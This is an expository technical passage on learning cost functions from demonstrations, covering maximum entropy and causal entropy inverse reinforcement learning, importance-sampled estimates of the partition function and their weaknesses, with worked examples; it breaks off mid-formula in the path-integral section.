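# Learning neural cost functions from demonstrations with sampled estimates of the partition function

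## The inference problem and the maximum entropy model

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring which cost an expert was keeping low, given records of the expert's behaviour. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost and an algorithm searches for behaviour that makes it small. Dvijotham and Todorov's *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010) traces the inverse problem to Kalman's 1964 work on the stability of control systems, which began a line of theory that used no data. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, with recorded behaviour as the input. The two names are now more or less interchangeable.

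A robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole illustrates the terms used here. The arm's *state* at any moment might include the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the peg. Many times a second, the arm takes an *action*, here a set of motor torques, and moves to a new state. The *dynamics* are the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state. They cover gravity, friction and contact forces, and may be random, since a peg sometimes slips. A *policy*, which roboticists often call a controller, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. A *cost function* scores states and actions, with lower scores being better, and the cost of a trajectory, c(τ), is the sum of the scores along it. Much of the literature instead uses a *reward*, which is the cost with its sign flipped.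 A *demonstration* is a recording of a run in which a person holds the arm and guides the peg into the hole.

### Why infer a cost

An engineer could try to write the cost for the peg by hand, starting with the distance between the peg's tip and the hole. But the cost should also penalize pressing too hard, scraping the surface and moving too fast, and each of these terms needs a weight. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives peg insertion from camera pixels as an example of a simple task with a non-trivial reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the same point with highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and a mild preference for one lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state the weights. They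 wrote that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

Dvijotham and Todorov were not persuaded, because they thought the difficulty of writing a cost was negligible compared with the difficulty of minimising one. For walking, they argued, a sensible cost is easy to state: keep the body's centre of mass off the ground, move towards the goal at a certain speed, and save energy. In 2010 the field lacked an algorithm that could find a controller for such a cost on a realistic body. Reinforcement learning has since become much better at this, which somewhat weakens the objection. The objection was always weaker for tasks such as driving, where the hard part is specifying the trade-offs.

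The other shortcut is to skip the cost and copy the actions, by training a model to predict what the expert does in each state. This works when the learner meets the same situations as the expert, but not on a highway, where the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which each attempted move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one and a few regions carried a hidden reward. A learner that inferred a reward and then planned with it came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that repeated the expert's action in cells it had seen in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The setup somewhat favored the first learner, because the true reward was a weighted sum of region indicators that it had been given, and it could use an exact planner.

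A cost is also compact, and it can in principle guide behaviour in places the expert never visited, which is its main commercial attraction. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps system that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. To their knowledge, it is the largest published application of the idea.

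### From matching behaviour to a probability model

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. As a heuristic, they chose a reward from the set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Finding this reward is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

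Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance without recovering the true reward. They described each state by a list of *features*, numbers indicating, for example, whether a car is in the right lane or touching another car, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The expected reward of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. If the learner's expected feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the vector of true weights has length at most one, the learner's expected reward is within ε of the expert's, whatever those weights are. Their algorithm alternates between choosing weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far and computing the best policy for those weights.

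In a driving simulator, the method reproduced five driving styles, judged by eye, from a two-minute demonstration of each. The learned weights mostly made sense: a collision had a weight of −0.077 for the careful driver and +0.234 for the one hitting as many cars as possible. However, the theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature totals, and the method has no principle for choosing among them.

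Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) supplied that principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They still required features to match, but applied this requirement to a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and chose the distribution with the highest *entropy* among those that satisfy it. Entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the matching requires.

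The form of the answer follows in a few lines. Let f(τ) be the feature total of a trajectory. We maximise the entropy subject to two constraints, that the mean of f under p equals its mean in the demonstrations and that the probabilities sum to one, and attach a multiplier to each, θ and λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 − θ·f(τ) − λ = 0,

so p(τ) is proportional to exp(−θ·f(τ)). The multiplier θ plays the part of the cost weights. Writing c(τ) for θ·f(τ), the *maximum entropy model* is

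p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,  with Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) over all possible trajectories.

Z is the *partition function*, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but high-cost mistakes are rarer than low-cost ones. The scale of the cost function matters as well as its shape, because multiplying every cost by ten describes an expert who almost never strays from the lowest-cost trajectory, while shrinking the costs towards zero describes one who behaves at random.

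Assigning probabilities to whole trajectories avoids a bias that can arise when each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. The trajectory model assigns each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model assigns one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others.

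The main test of the maximum entropy model used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model used 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. The route that the fitted model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival method of inferring costs. The gain over the rival is statistically significant but small. The stronger argument for the model is that it assigns a probability to every route, including imperfect ones, which makes it possible to fit costs by maximum likelihood.

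### The likelihood and its gradient

Suppose the cost c_θ has adjustable parameters θ, and that there are N demonstrations, τ₁ to τ_N. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing θ so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible under the model. Taking the logarithm, flipping the sign and dividing by N gives the quantity to minimise:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c_θ(τᵢ) + log Z(θ).

The left-hand term is the average cost of the demonstrations. Minimising it alone would be useless, since assigning every trajectory a cost of minus a million would make it very low. The log Z term prevents this because it grows when the cost of any trajectory falls, so the fit can improve only by lowering the cost of the demonstrations relative to that of the other possible trajectories.

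To improve θ step by step one needs the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The average is easy to differentiate. For the other term, the chain rule gives

∇log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(−c_θ(τ)) · (−∇c_θ(τ)) = −Σ p(τ) ∇c_θ(τ),

because exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z is just the model's own probability p(τ). Hence

∇L = (mean of ∇c_θ over the demonstrations) − (mean of ∇c_θ over trajectories drawn from the model).

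A step against this gradient lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of behavior that is currently likely under the model. The two effects balance when the means are equal. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, ∇c_θ is the feature vector itself, and equal means are exactly the feature matching that Abbeel and Ng required. In that case L is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, because its second derivative is the variance of the features under the model, which cannot be negative.

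The derivation of the gradient does not require the cost to be a weighted sum, so the same formula holds when c_θ is a neural network, with ∇c_θ computed by backpropagation. However, the problem is no longer convex and the feature-matching argument no longer applies, so the procedure has to be justified by maximum likelihood alone.

### Four trajectories

A case small enough to compute by hand shows the machinery at work. Suppose that only four trajectories are possible, A, B, C and D, with a single feature whose values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. For the peg, the feature might count how often it hits the rim of the hole. The cost is θ times the feature, and the first guess is θ = 1. Then

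Z = e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻⁴ = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.018 = 1.52.

Dividing each term by Z gives the probabilities, and weighting the feature values by these gives the model's mean feature, 0.468.

The four demonstrations are A, A, A and B. Their mean feature is 0.25, so the gradient of L is 0.25 − 0.468 = −0.218. Because the gradient is negative, L falls as θ rises. The expert hit the rim less often than the model predicts, so a hit must cost more than the initial θ implies. Raising θ until the model's mean feature is also 0.25 gives θ ≈ 1.54.

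| Trajectory | Feature | exp(−cost) at θ = 1 | Probability at θ = 1 | Probability at θ = 1.54 | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.792 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.242 | 0.170 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0 |

The fitted model has to match the mean in the demonstrations, but not their frequencies. It gives some probability to C and D, which the expert never produced, and gives B less than its observed frequency of one quarter.

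If all four demonstrations in the example had been A, their mean feature would have been 0. The model's mean is above 0 for every finite θ, so the gradient would have stayed negative and θ would have grown without limit. Flawless demonstrations identify the best trajectory but don't limit how much worse the others are, so in practice a penalty on large weights has to keep θ finite.

### What an exact Z requires

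With four trajectories Z is a sum of four terms. With ten possible actions at each of fifty time steps there are 10⁵⁰ action sequences, and listing them is out of the question. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list by working backwards in time. Let Z(s) be the total weight of everything that can still happen from state s onwards. Start with Z(s) = 1 at the end of the horizon and step back with

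Z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σₐ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A forward pass then computes how often the model expects to visit each state, which is all that the gradient needs when the cost depends only on states.

The recursion is efficient, but it has two requirements that robot problems seldom meet. It uses P, so the dynamics must be known, and it computes a value for every state, so the states must be few enough to list. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Ten grid points for each of these fourteen numbers make 10¹⁴ states, not counting the state of the peg. Rawat and Rust state that, in general, the number of grid states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and one backward sweep of ordinary planning takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the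 square of the number of states.

The computation has to run again after each change to θ, which Dvijotham and Todorov identified as the bottleneck of the maximum entropy method. They showed that computing Z is equivalent to solving the forward control problem, so recomputing Z at each step means solving a complete control problem each time. They thought such methods were unlikely to scale to interesting physical systems, and cited the aerobatic helicopter project of Abbeel and colleagues, who abandoned apprenticeship learning and recorded reference flights by human pilots instead. Their own method infers the expert's value function (the cost still to come from each state), then computes the cost from it. On grid problems, it matched the maximum entropy result about 20 times faster. But it works within a special class of control problems, and it still requires knowing how the system moves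 when uncontrolled.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that even where the conditions hold, the published algorithms and most of the code based on them compute the visit frequencies only approximately. The original authors confirmed this. Snoswell et al. wrote an exact version, which recovered rewards better in their experiments. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the longest demonstration, and it also needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities.

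Although the taxi study had a complete road map and deterministic turns, it summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than all possible ones, mainly for speed. When a robot's dynamics are unknown, the natural extension of this approximation is to estimate the full sum from sampled runs of the system.

### Random dynamics and maximum causal entropy

So far the expert has in effect chosen a trajectory. When the dynamics are random the expert chooses only the actions, and chance decides the rest. Ziebart and colleagues extended their 2008 model to this case by multiplying in the probability of the chance events:

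p(τ) = (1/Z) · exp(−c(τ)) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

They derived this form by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues called that derivation heuristic and found a rigorous one. The formula gives the distribution that matches the features while staying as close as possible, in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), to the distribution the dynamics alone would produce. The rigorous derivation does not change the formula, which has a flaw.

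Suppose an expert must choose between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal chances. The gamble costs 5 on average, so a sensible expert mostly takes the sure option. In the trajectory-level model, the gamble has a total weight of ½e⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.500, and the sure option has a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.500/0.518, or 96%. Without the factor of ½ for chance, the probability would be 98%. The exponential makes the weight of the bad outcome almost zero, so the gamble's weight comes almost entirely from the zero-cost outcome, and the model treats the gamble like a sure cost of 0.69.

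The model's outcome probabilities are just as odd. Among trajectories in which the expert gambles, the losing outcome has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, although the coin is fair. This distribution would require an expert who could choose the outcome as well as the action, so no policy in the real world produces it.

This matters for inferring costs. Suppose an expert takes the sure option 73% of the time. Scaling the true costs up makes the gamble even more likely under the trajectory-level model, and scaling them down makes the model indifferent between the two options. No positive scaling gives the sure option a probability above about 50.5%. The fit can match the expert's caution only by distorting the costs, for instance by assigning the bad outcome or the gamble itself a higher cost than its true one.

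Gleave and Toyer trace the bias to the entropy that the model maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory splits into two parts, one from the randomness of the actions and one from the randomness of the transitions. Maximising the sum rewards actions with uncertain outcomes simply for being uncertain. The cure is to count only the randomness of the actions, each judged on what the expert knew when choosing it. This quantity is the *causal entropy*, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built the repaired model on it. They kept the feature matching, took the dynamics as given and maximised the causal entropy alone. In terms of costs, the solution is a recursion that runs backwards in time:

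Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = −log Σₐ exp(−Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)).

Q is the cost of an action plus the expected future cost, V is a softened minimum of Q over the actions, and π is the resulting policy. With an ordinary minimum instead of the softened one, the recursion becomes the textbook method for computing an optimal policy.

Unlike the earlier model, this one averages over chance before taking the exponential, so the gamble enters at its expected cost of 5. Its probability is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴), or 27%, and the sure option has the remaining 73%. Scaling up the costs now makes the expert choose the sure option more reliably, as it should.

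The gradient is still the demonstration mean minus the model mean, but the model mean is now taken over trajectories that the policy π produces under the real dynamics. The 2010 paper also proves that the causal model has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among all methods that predict the expert's actions one at a time from what has happened so far, where the worst case is taken over every behaviour with the same feature averages. The trajectory-level model lacks this guarantee.

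Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long. A maximum-margin method, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such cost existed. The controller that was optimal for the causal model's cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. Theory guarantees that it will do at least as well when costs are quadratic in the state and action, as they were here. The experiment did not compare the causal model with the 2008 one, so the reasons to prefer it under random dynamics are still the argument about gambles and the prediction guarantee.

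When the dynamics are deterministic, the transition part of the entropy is zero and the two models coincide. The arm with its peg is nearly deterministic, and for such systems the simpler form p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z introduces little error. The causal model is also no easier to compute. Its recursion averages over next states for every state and action, so, like the exact Z, it requires known dynamics and a small set of states.

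## Estimating the partition function from suboptimal trajectories

A set of sampled trajectories can replace the sum over all trajectories if each sample gets the right weight. This is *importance sampling*, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another.

### Weighting the samples

Suppose we draw M trajectories, τ₁ to τ_M, from a *sampling distribution* q, for instance by running a controller that picks actions at random. These are the *background samples*. To get Z from them, multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(τ):

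Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)].

The right-hand side is the average of the bracket over trajectories drawn from q, so the average over the actual draws estimates it:

Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ,  with wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

The factor 1/q(τⱼ) corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory. If q produces one trajectory ten times as often as another of equal cost, each draw of the first counts a tenth as much. With continuous states and actions, the sums become integrals and q becomes a density, but the argument is the same.

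Ẑ is an *unbiased* estimate of Z, meaning that over many repetitions it averages exactly Z for any number of samples M, as long as q gives some probability to every trajectory that contributes to Z. The condition is needed because the average covers only the region where q is positive, as a short proof in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) shows. If a sampler in the four-trajectory example never produced A, its estimate at θ = 1 would converge to 0.52 instead of 1.52.

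The ideal sampling distribution q is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), because every importance weight then equals Z and a single sample gives Z exactly. But this q is the maximum entropy model itself, and sampling from it requires solving the control problem for the current cost. In practice, q only approximates this distribution, and the quality of the estimate depends on how close the approximation is.

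Fitting a cost requires the gradient of log Z. Putting Ẑ in place of Z and differentiating gives

∇L ≈ (mean of ∇c_θ over the demonstrations) − Σⱼ w̄ⱼ ∇c_θ(τⱼ),  with w̄ⱼ = wⱼ / Σₖ wₖ,

because the derivative of each wⱼ is −wⱼ∇c_θ(τⱼ). The average over the model has become a weighted average over the background samples. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, derive this form for an arbitrary nonlinear cost. Statisticians call the estimate *self-normalised*, because the weights w̄ⱼ sum to one by construction. Any constant factor in q cancels, so it is enough to know q up to a constant.

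The estimate is biased because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018), the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the squared bias shrinks as 1/M², faster than the variance, which shrinks as 1/M. The bias hardly matters with thousands of samples, but it can be large with the few dozen that robot experiments often have.

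### Why the samples should be suboptimal

The background samples supply the part of the gradient that raises costs. If these samples were the demonstrations again, with equal weights, the two terms of the gradient would cancel and the cost function would never change. For example, if a robot arm has recorded only clean peg insertions, the data contain no evidence that scraping the surface is bad. Runs in which the peg hits the rim or jams halfway provide examples of what the cost function should penalise. Finn, Levine and Abbeel note that earlier sampling methods needed a set of such "suboptimal" samples in addition to the demonstrations.

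Nobody has to label these runs as failures. If a random run happens to be as good as a demonstration, training raises its cost, but lowering the cost of similar demonstrations counteracts the increase.

Each run's weight contains exp(−c), so a bad run that already has a high cost under the current cost function barely affects the gradient. In the example at θ = 1, trajectory D has only 1.2% of the model's probability. The informative runs are those that currently have a low cost but that the expert would not produce. Early in the fit, when the cost function is nearly flat, almost any bad run qualifies. Later, only near misses do, and a random controller seldom produces one on a task like peg insertion.

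### How the unknown dynamics cancel

The importance weight contains q(τ), the probability of a whole trajectory, which seems to require the dynamics after all. Running a policy π produces a trajectory with probability

q(τ) = P(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

and P is unknown. But the trajectory-level model for random dynamics multiplies exp(−c(τ)) by the same factors P, so they cancel when one divides the model by q. The weight that remains is

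w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ).

Running the physical robot already samples from the dynamics, so the calculation needs only the probabilities with which the controller chose its actions, which the engineer can log.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this cancellation. They start from a *baseline policy*, and write Q(τ) for the distribution of trajectories that it produces under the real dynamics. They then look for the distribution P that solves

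minimise Σ P(τ) ln[P(τ)/Q(τ)]  subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i,

where f̂ᵢ is the mean of feature i in the demonstrations. The quantity being minimised is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution stays as close to the baseline as it can while matching the expert's features to within a tolerance. A calculation with multipliers, like the one for maximum entropy, gives

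P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

(Their θ are reward weights, with the opposite sign.) Now split Q(τ) into D(τ), the probability of the state transitions, and U(τ), the probability of the baseline's actions. Samples from another policy π have probability D(τ)π(τ), so D cancels and the weight of a sample is

[U(τ)/π(τ)] · exp(−θ·f(τ)).

If the samples come from the baseline policy itself, the ratio is 1. If the baseline is uniform and all trajectories have the same length, U is constant and the method is equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as Snoswell and colleagues later pointed out. They also adapted the estimator to the maximum entropy model by setting U to 1, but warned that the result may be biased when trajectories differ in length.

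In the loss, the tolerances become a penalty Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|, which keeps the weights finite and tends to set those of unhelpful features to zero. In the small example, θ grew without limit when all four demonstrations were A. With a tolerance of 0.1, it stops at about 2.4, where the model's mean feature is 0.1. Boularias and colleagues set each tolerance using a statistical bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. They do not assume that the expert is optimal, and they bound the gap in expected return between the expert and the fitted distribution by the same sum, Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

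The cancellation relies on the trajectory-level treatment of chance, a drawback that could matter a good deal for a car in traffic. Given a choice between a sure cost of 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 10, a relative entropy model with a uniform baseline gives the gamble a 96% probability, the same as the 2008 model does. The dynamics would also cancel under the maximum causal entropy model, but the weight would then contain that model's own policy, and finding that policy means solving the recursion that the samples were supposed to replace.

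### A sample that misses the best trajectory

With θ = 1, the four trajectories from earlier have Z = 1.52 and a gradient of −0.218. Suppose the sampler is uniform, so q is ¼ for each trajectory, and four draws give B, C, C and D.

| Draw | Feature | exp(−cost) | Importance weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 1.472 | 0.560 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.541 | 0.206 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.541 | 0.206 |
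| D | 4 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.028 |

The mean importance weight is 0.66, less than half of Z. The weighted mean of the feature is 1.50, so the estimated gradient is 0.25 − 1.50 = −1.25. This has the right sign, but its magnitude is nearly six times too large. Such a result is not unusual, since four uniform draws miss A 32% of the time.

Reusing the same four samples is worse, because repeated steps would increase θ forever instead of stopping at the correct value of 1.54. The smallest feature value among the samples is 1, so their weighted mean is always at least 1 and the gradient is always at most −0.75.

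The usual check on a weighted sample is its *effective sample size*,

M_eff = 1 / Σⱼ w̄ⱼ².

Owen's slides give a simple motivation using M independent values with the same variance σ², averaged with fixed weights w̄ⱼ. Their weighted average has variance σ² Σ w̄ⱼ², the same as a plain average of 1/Σ w̄ⱼ² values. The number 1/Σ w̄ⱼ² is M when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

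The sample B, C, C and D has an effective sample size of 2.5 out of 4, which looks good even though the sample leaves out A, which holds two thirds of the model's probability. Drawing each of the four trajectories exactly once would have given Z without error, but with an effective sample size of only 2.0. The effective sample size is higher without A because A dominates the weights when it is present, and leaving it out makes them more even.

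The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights of the sampled trajectories, so it does not account for regions that the sampler missed. Elvira and colleagues list this among several flaws in the formula, which they estimate thousands of publications have used. In one of their tests, the target was a standard normal distribution and the sampler was the same distribution shifted by up to three standard deviations. The formula overstated the true effective sample size for every shift, and the overstatement grew with the shift.

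*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) tests a situation close to the one in the example, using five samplers on a target with five separate peaks. The effective sample size was 79% of the 2,500 draws with one sampler on each peak, and still 73% with all five on the same peak. The paper proposes a second measure, the number of samplers that contribute something distinct, which fell from 5.0 to 1.0 between the two cases. This measure detects crowding, but it still cannot count peaks that no sampler has reached. Using it to decide when to relocate some of the samplers raised the average number of peaks covered from 3.6 to 4.9. However, many of the new locations came from uniform draws over a two-dimensional square, and the space of 100-step torque sequences cannot be covered with so little computation.

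Other diagnostics share the weakness. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that a test based on the estimated variance will, with high probability, be passed by a sample size that does not depend on the problem. They prefer to check the largest sample's share of the total weight, but they give a counterexample to this test too. In their example, the sampler is uniform over 1,000 points, while the target puts about half of its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Fifty draws miss the special point 95% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 50, the maximum, but the estimate of the total probability is 0.5 instead of 1.

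A low effective sample size is a good reason to look at the sampler again, whereas a high one shows only that no single draw dominates. Owen tried to estimate the small probability that a software project would take more than 70 days, using a sampler that made every task four times as long on average. His 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and took 200,000 draws, which gave an effective sample size of 7,470. A low value can still be a false alarm, because Elvira and colleagues found cases with a deliberately broad sampler in which the formula underestimated the effective sample size.

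In inverse optimal control, the demonstrations can be used to check the sampler, because they are examples of trajectories that ought to have high probability. Many other applications of importance sampling lack such a check. If the demonstrations all have features that no background sample comes near, the sampler has missed a region. In the example, three of the four demonstrations have a feature value of 0, and none of the samples does.

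### Why the estimate of log Z is too low

The loss contains log Z, and an unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z does not give an unbiased estimate of log Z. Because the logarithm is concave, overestimating Z raises log Ẑ by less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is therefore below log Z unless Ẑ never varies.

A single uniform draw from the four trajectories gives an estimate of 4, 1.47, 0.54 or 0.07, depending on the trajectory drawn. The mean of these estimates is exactly Z, 1.52, but the mean of their logarithms is −0.36, while log Z is 0.42. With four draws, the mean logarithm over all possible outcomes is 0.26. For large samples, the gap between log Z and the mean logarithm is approximately the variance of the weights divided by 2NZ², where N is the number of samples.

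So the sampled loss is on average lower than the true loss, and the error is largest for costs that make the weights most uneven. Comparing two candidate costs by their sampled losses therefore favours the one for which the sampler is less suited. An optimiser can exploit the same error by lowering the cost where there are no samples, since that leaves Ẑ unchanged.

The single-draw case also shows that an unbiased estimate can be too low most of the time. Three of the four possible values are below Z, and one large value raises the mean to Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, in general, importance sampling needs about exp(K) samples, where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. With far fewer samples, the estimate of Z is very likely to be well below the true value, and with far more it is accurate. The threshold is sharp only if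 the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean under the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem includes this condition explicitly, while the short version in their abstract does not.

### The problem with long trajectories

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its time steps, so its importance weight is a product too. Small mismatches between the sampler and the model therefore multiply across time steps.

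Suppose the sampler is quite good, and at each step the logarithm of the ratio between model and sampler has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A typical step is then off by about 20%. Variances of independent errors add, so after 100 steps the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 100 × 0.04 = 4. If that logarithm is roughly normal, the weights are log-normal, and the effective fraction of a large sample is

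(mean weight)² / (mean squared weight) = exp(−variance) = exp(−4),

or about 2%.

| Time steps | Variance of the log weight | Effective fraction of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 2 | 14% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 8 | 0.03% |

The arms in Finn and colleagues' experiments received 20 commands a second for only five seconds, or 100 steps per run. Under these assumptions, a sample worth 100 equally weighted trajectories would take about 5,500 runs. Real errors at neighbouring steps are seldom independent, and if they tend to have the same sign, the variance grows faster than in the table.

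Effective sample size is based on variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis argue overstates how many samples are needed. Their own criterion requires fewer samples, but the number still grows exponentially with the divergence K. When each step contributes equally to K, doubling the trajectory's length doubles K and so squares the required number of samples.

A uniform sampler does far worse than the good sampler in the table. In a 100-step task with two actions at each step, one costing 2 more than the other, the expert picks the lower-cost action 88% of the time under the maximum entropy model. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for the divergence in a system of independent two-way choices gives K ≈ 33 here. Estimating Z from random action sequences would then take something like 10¹⁴ runs, give or take a few powers of ten, which is more than any robot can perform. The error of importance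 sampling still shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, whatever the dimension, but the constant in front of that rate becomes enormous, as the lecture notes in UBC's *Monte Carlo methods* observe.

The cost also changes during fitting, so a sampler that was adequate for the first guess can be inadequate for the final cost. In the small example, the fit raises θ from 1 to 1.54, which concentrates the model on A and moves it further from uniform.

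### What the relative entropy experiments found

Boularias and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a uniform sampler on two small problems. In both, they tested a learned reward by computing its optimal policy with the true dynamics, so any shortfall in performance came from the reward rather than from errors in learning a policy.

The first was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, each a position and a velocity. The car could accelerate or brake along either axis or do nothing. These actions worked 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for leaving the track. There were ten demonstrations and three features: one for the finish, one for leaving the track and a constant.

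The relative entropy method learned a reward close to the true one, and the resulting policy was nearly optimal. The same was true of a maximum entropy method that first estimated the dynamics from random runs. The authors explain that the dynamics were easy to estimate here. The second method was given the possible transitions between states and needed only their success probabilities, and every race began on the same line, so a few runs were enough. A third method, which ran reinforcement learning from scratch after every change to the reward, did worse because it needed far more samples.

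The two entropy methods performed differently on the second problem, a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Moves succeeded 70% of the time, the goal was in one corner, and about a third of the other cells carried a penalty. Each trajectory started from a random cell, so random trajectories gave only a poor estimate of the dynamics. The method that relied on this estimate failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and its policy earned an average reward of about zero. The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten random 100-step trajectories.

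Ten samples are very few given the calculations above, and they probably worked partly because the test was forgiving. Many different rewards have the same optimal policy, so a gradient that is wrong in size but roughly right in direction can be enough. The estimate of Z may have been very poor, as it was for B, C, C and D, and the test would not have revealed it. The grid result is good evidence that a wrong model of the dynamics can be more harmful than noisy weights, but weaker evidence that the weights were accurate.

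The third experiment was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball tied to a cup by a string and catches it in the cup. States and actions are continuous, and the authors did not think any model could describe the dynamics accurately, so they left out the model-based method. They recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They used 29 quantities, such as positions, velocities, and the distance and angle between ball and cup, each with ten overlapping time windows, which made 290 features.

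There was no true reward to compare with, so success was measured by whether the ball landed in the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward whose optimised policies caught the ball 100% of the time, averaged over three repetitions. The competing method that used reinforcement learning in its inner loop needed more trajectories.

Two details make this result less impressive than it sounds. One of the 29 quantities was a yes-or-no indicator that the ball was in the cup, which is almost the goal. The policy search also started from the seven other human recordings, altered slightly so that the ball just missed. The learned reward therefore only had to guide the correction of a nearly successful throw, which is much easier than producing one from scratch.

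### Sampling near the demonstrations

If uniform sampling almost never reaches the region the expert visits, an obvious remedy is to sample near the demonstrations. Two methods do this. Both are based on *path integrals*, a formulation of optimal control that computes controls by averaging over sampled noisy trajectories.

The earlier was that of Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, from 2011. They assume that random noise enters the system through the same channels as the controls, and that controls are cheap where the noise is large. Given a set of K trajectories that includes the demonstrations, they assign trajectory m the probability

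exp(−S(τₘ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(−S(τₖ)/λ),

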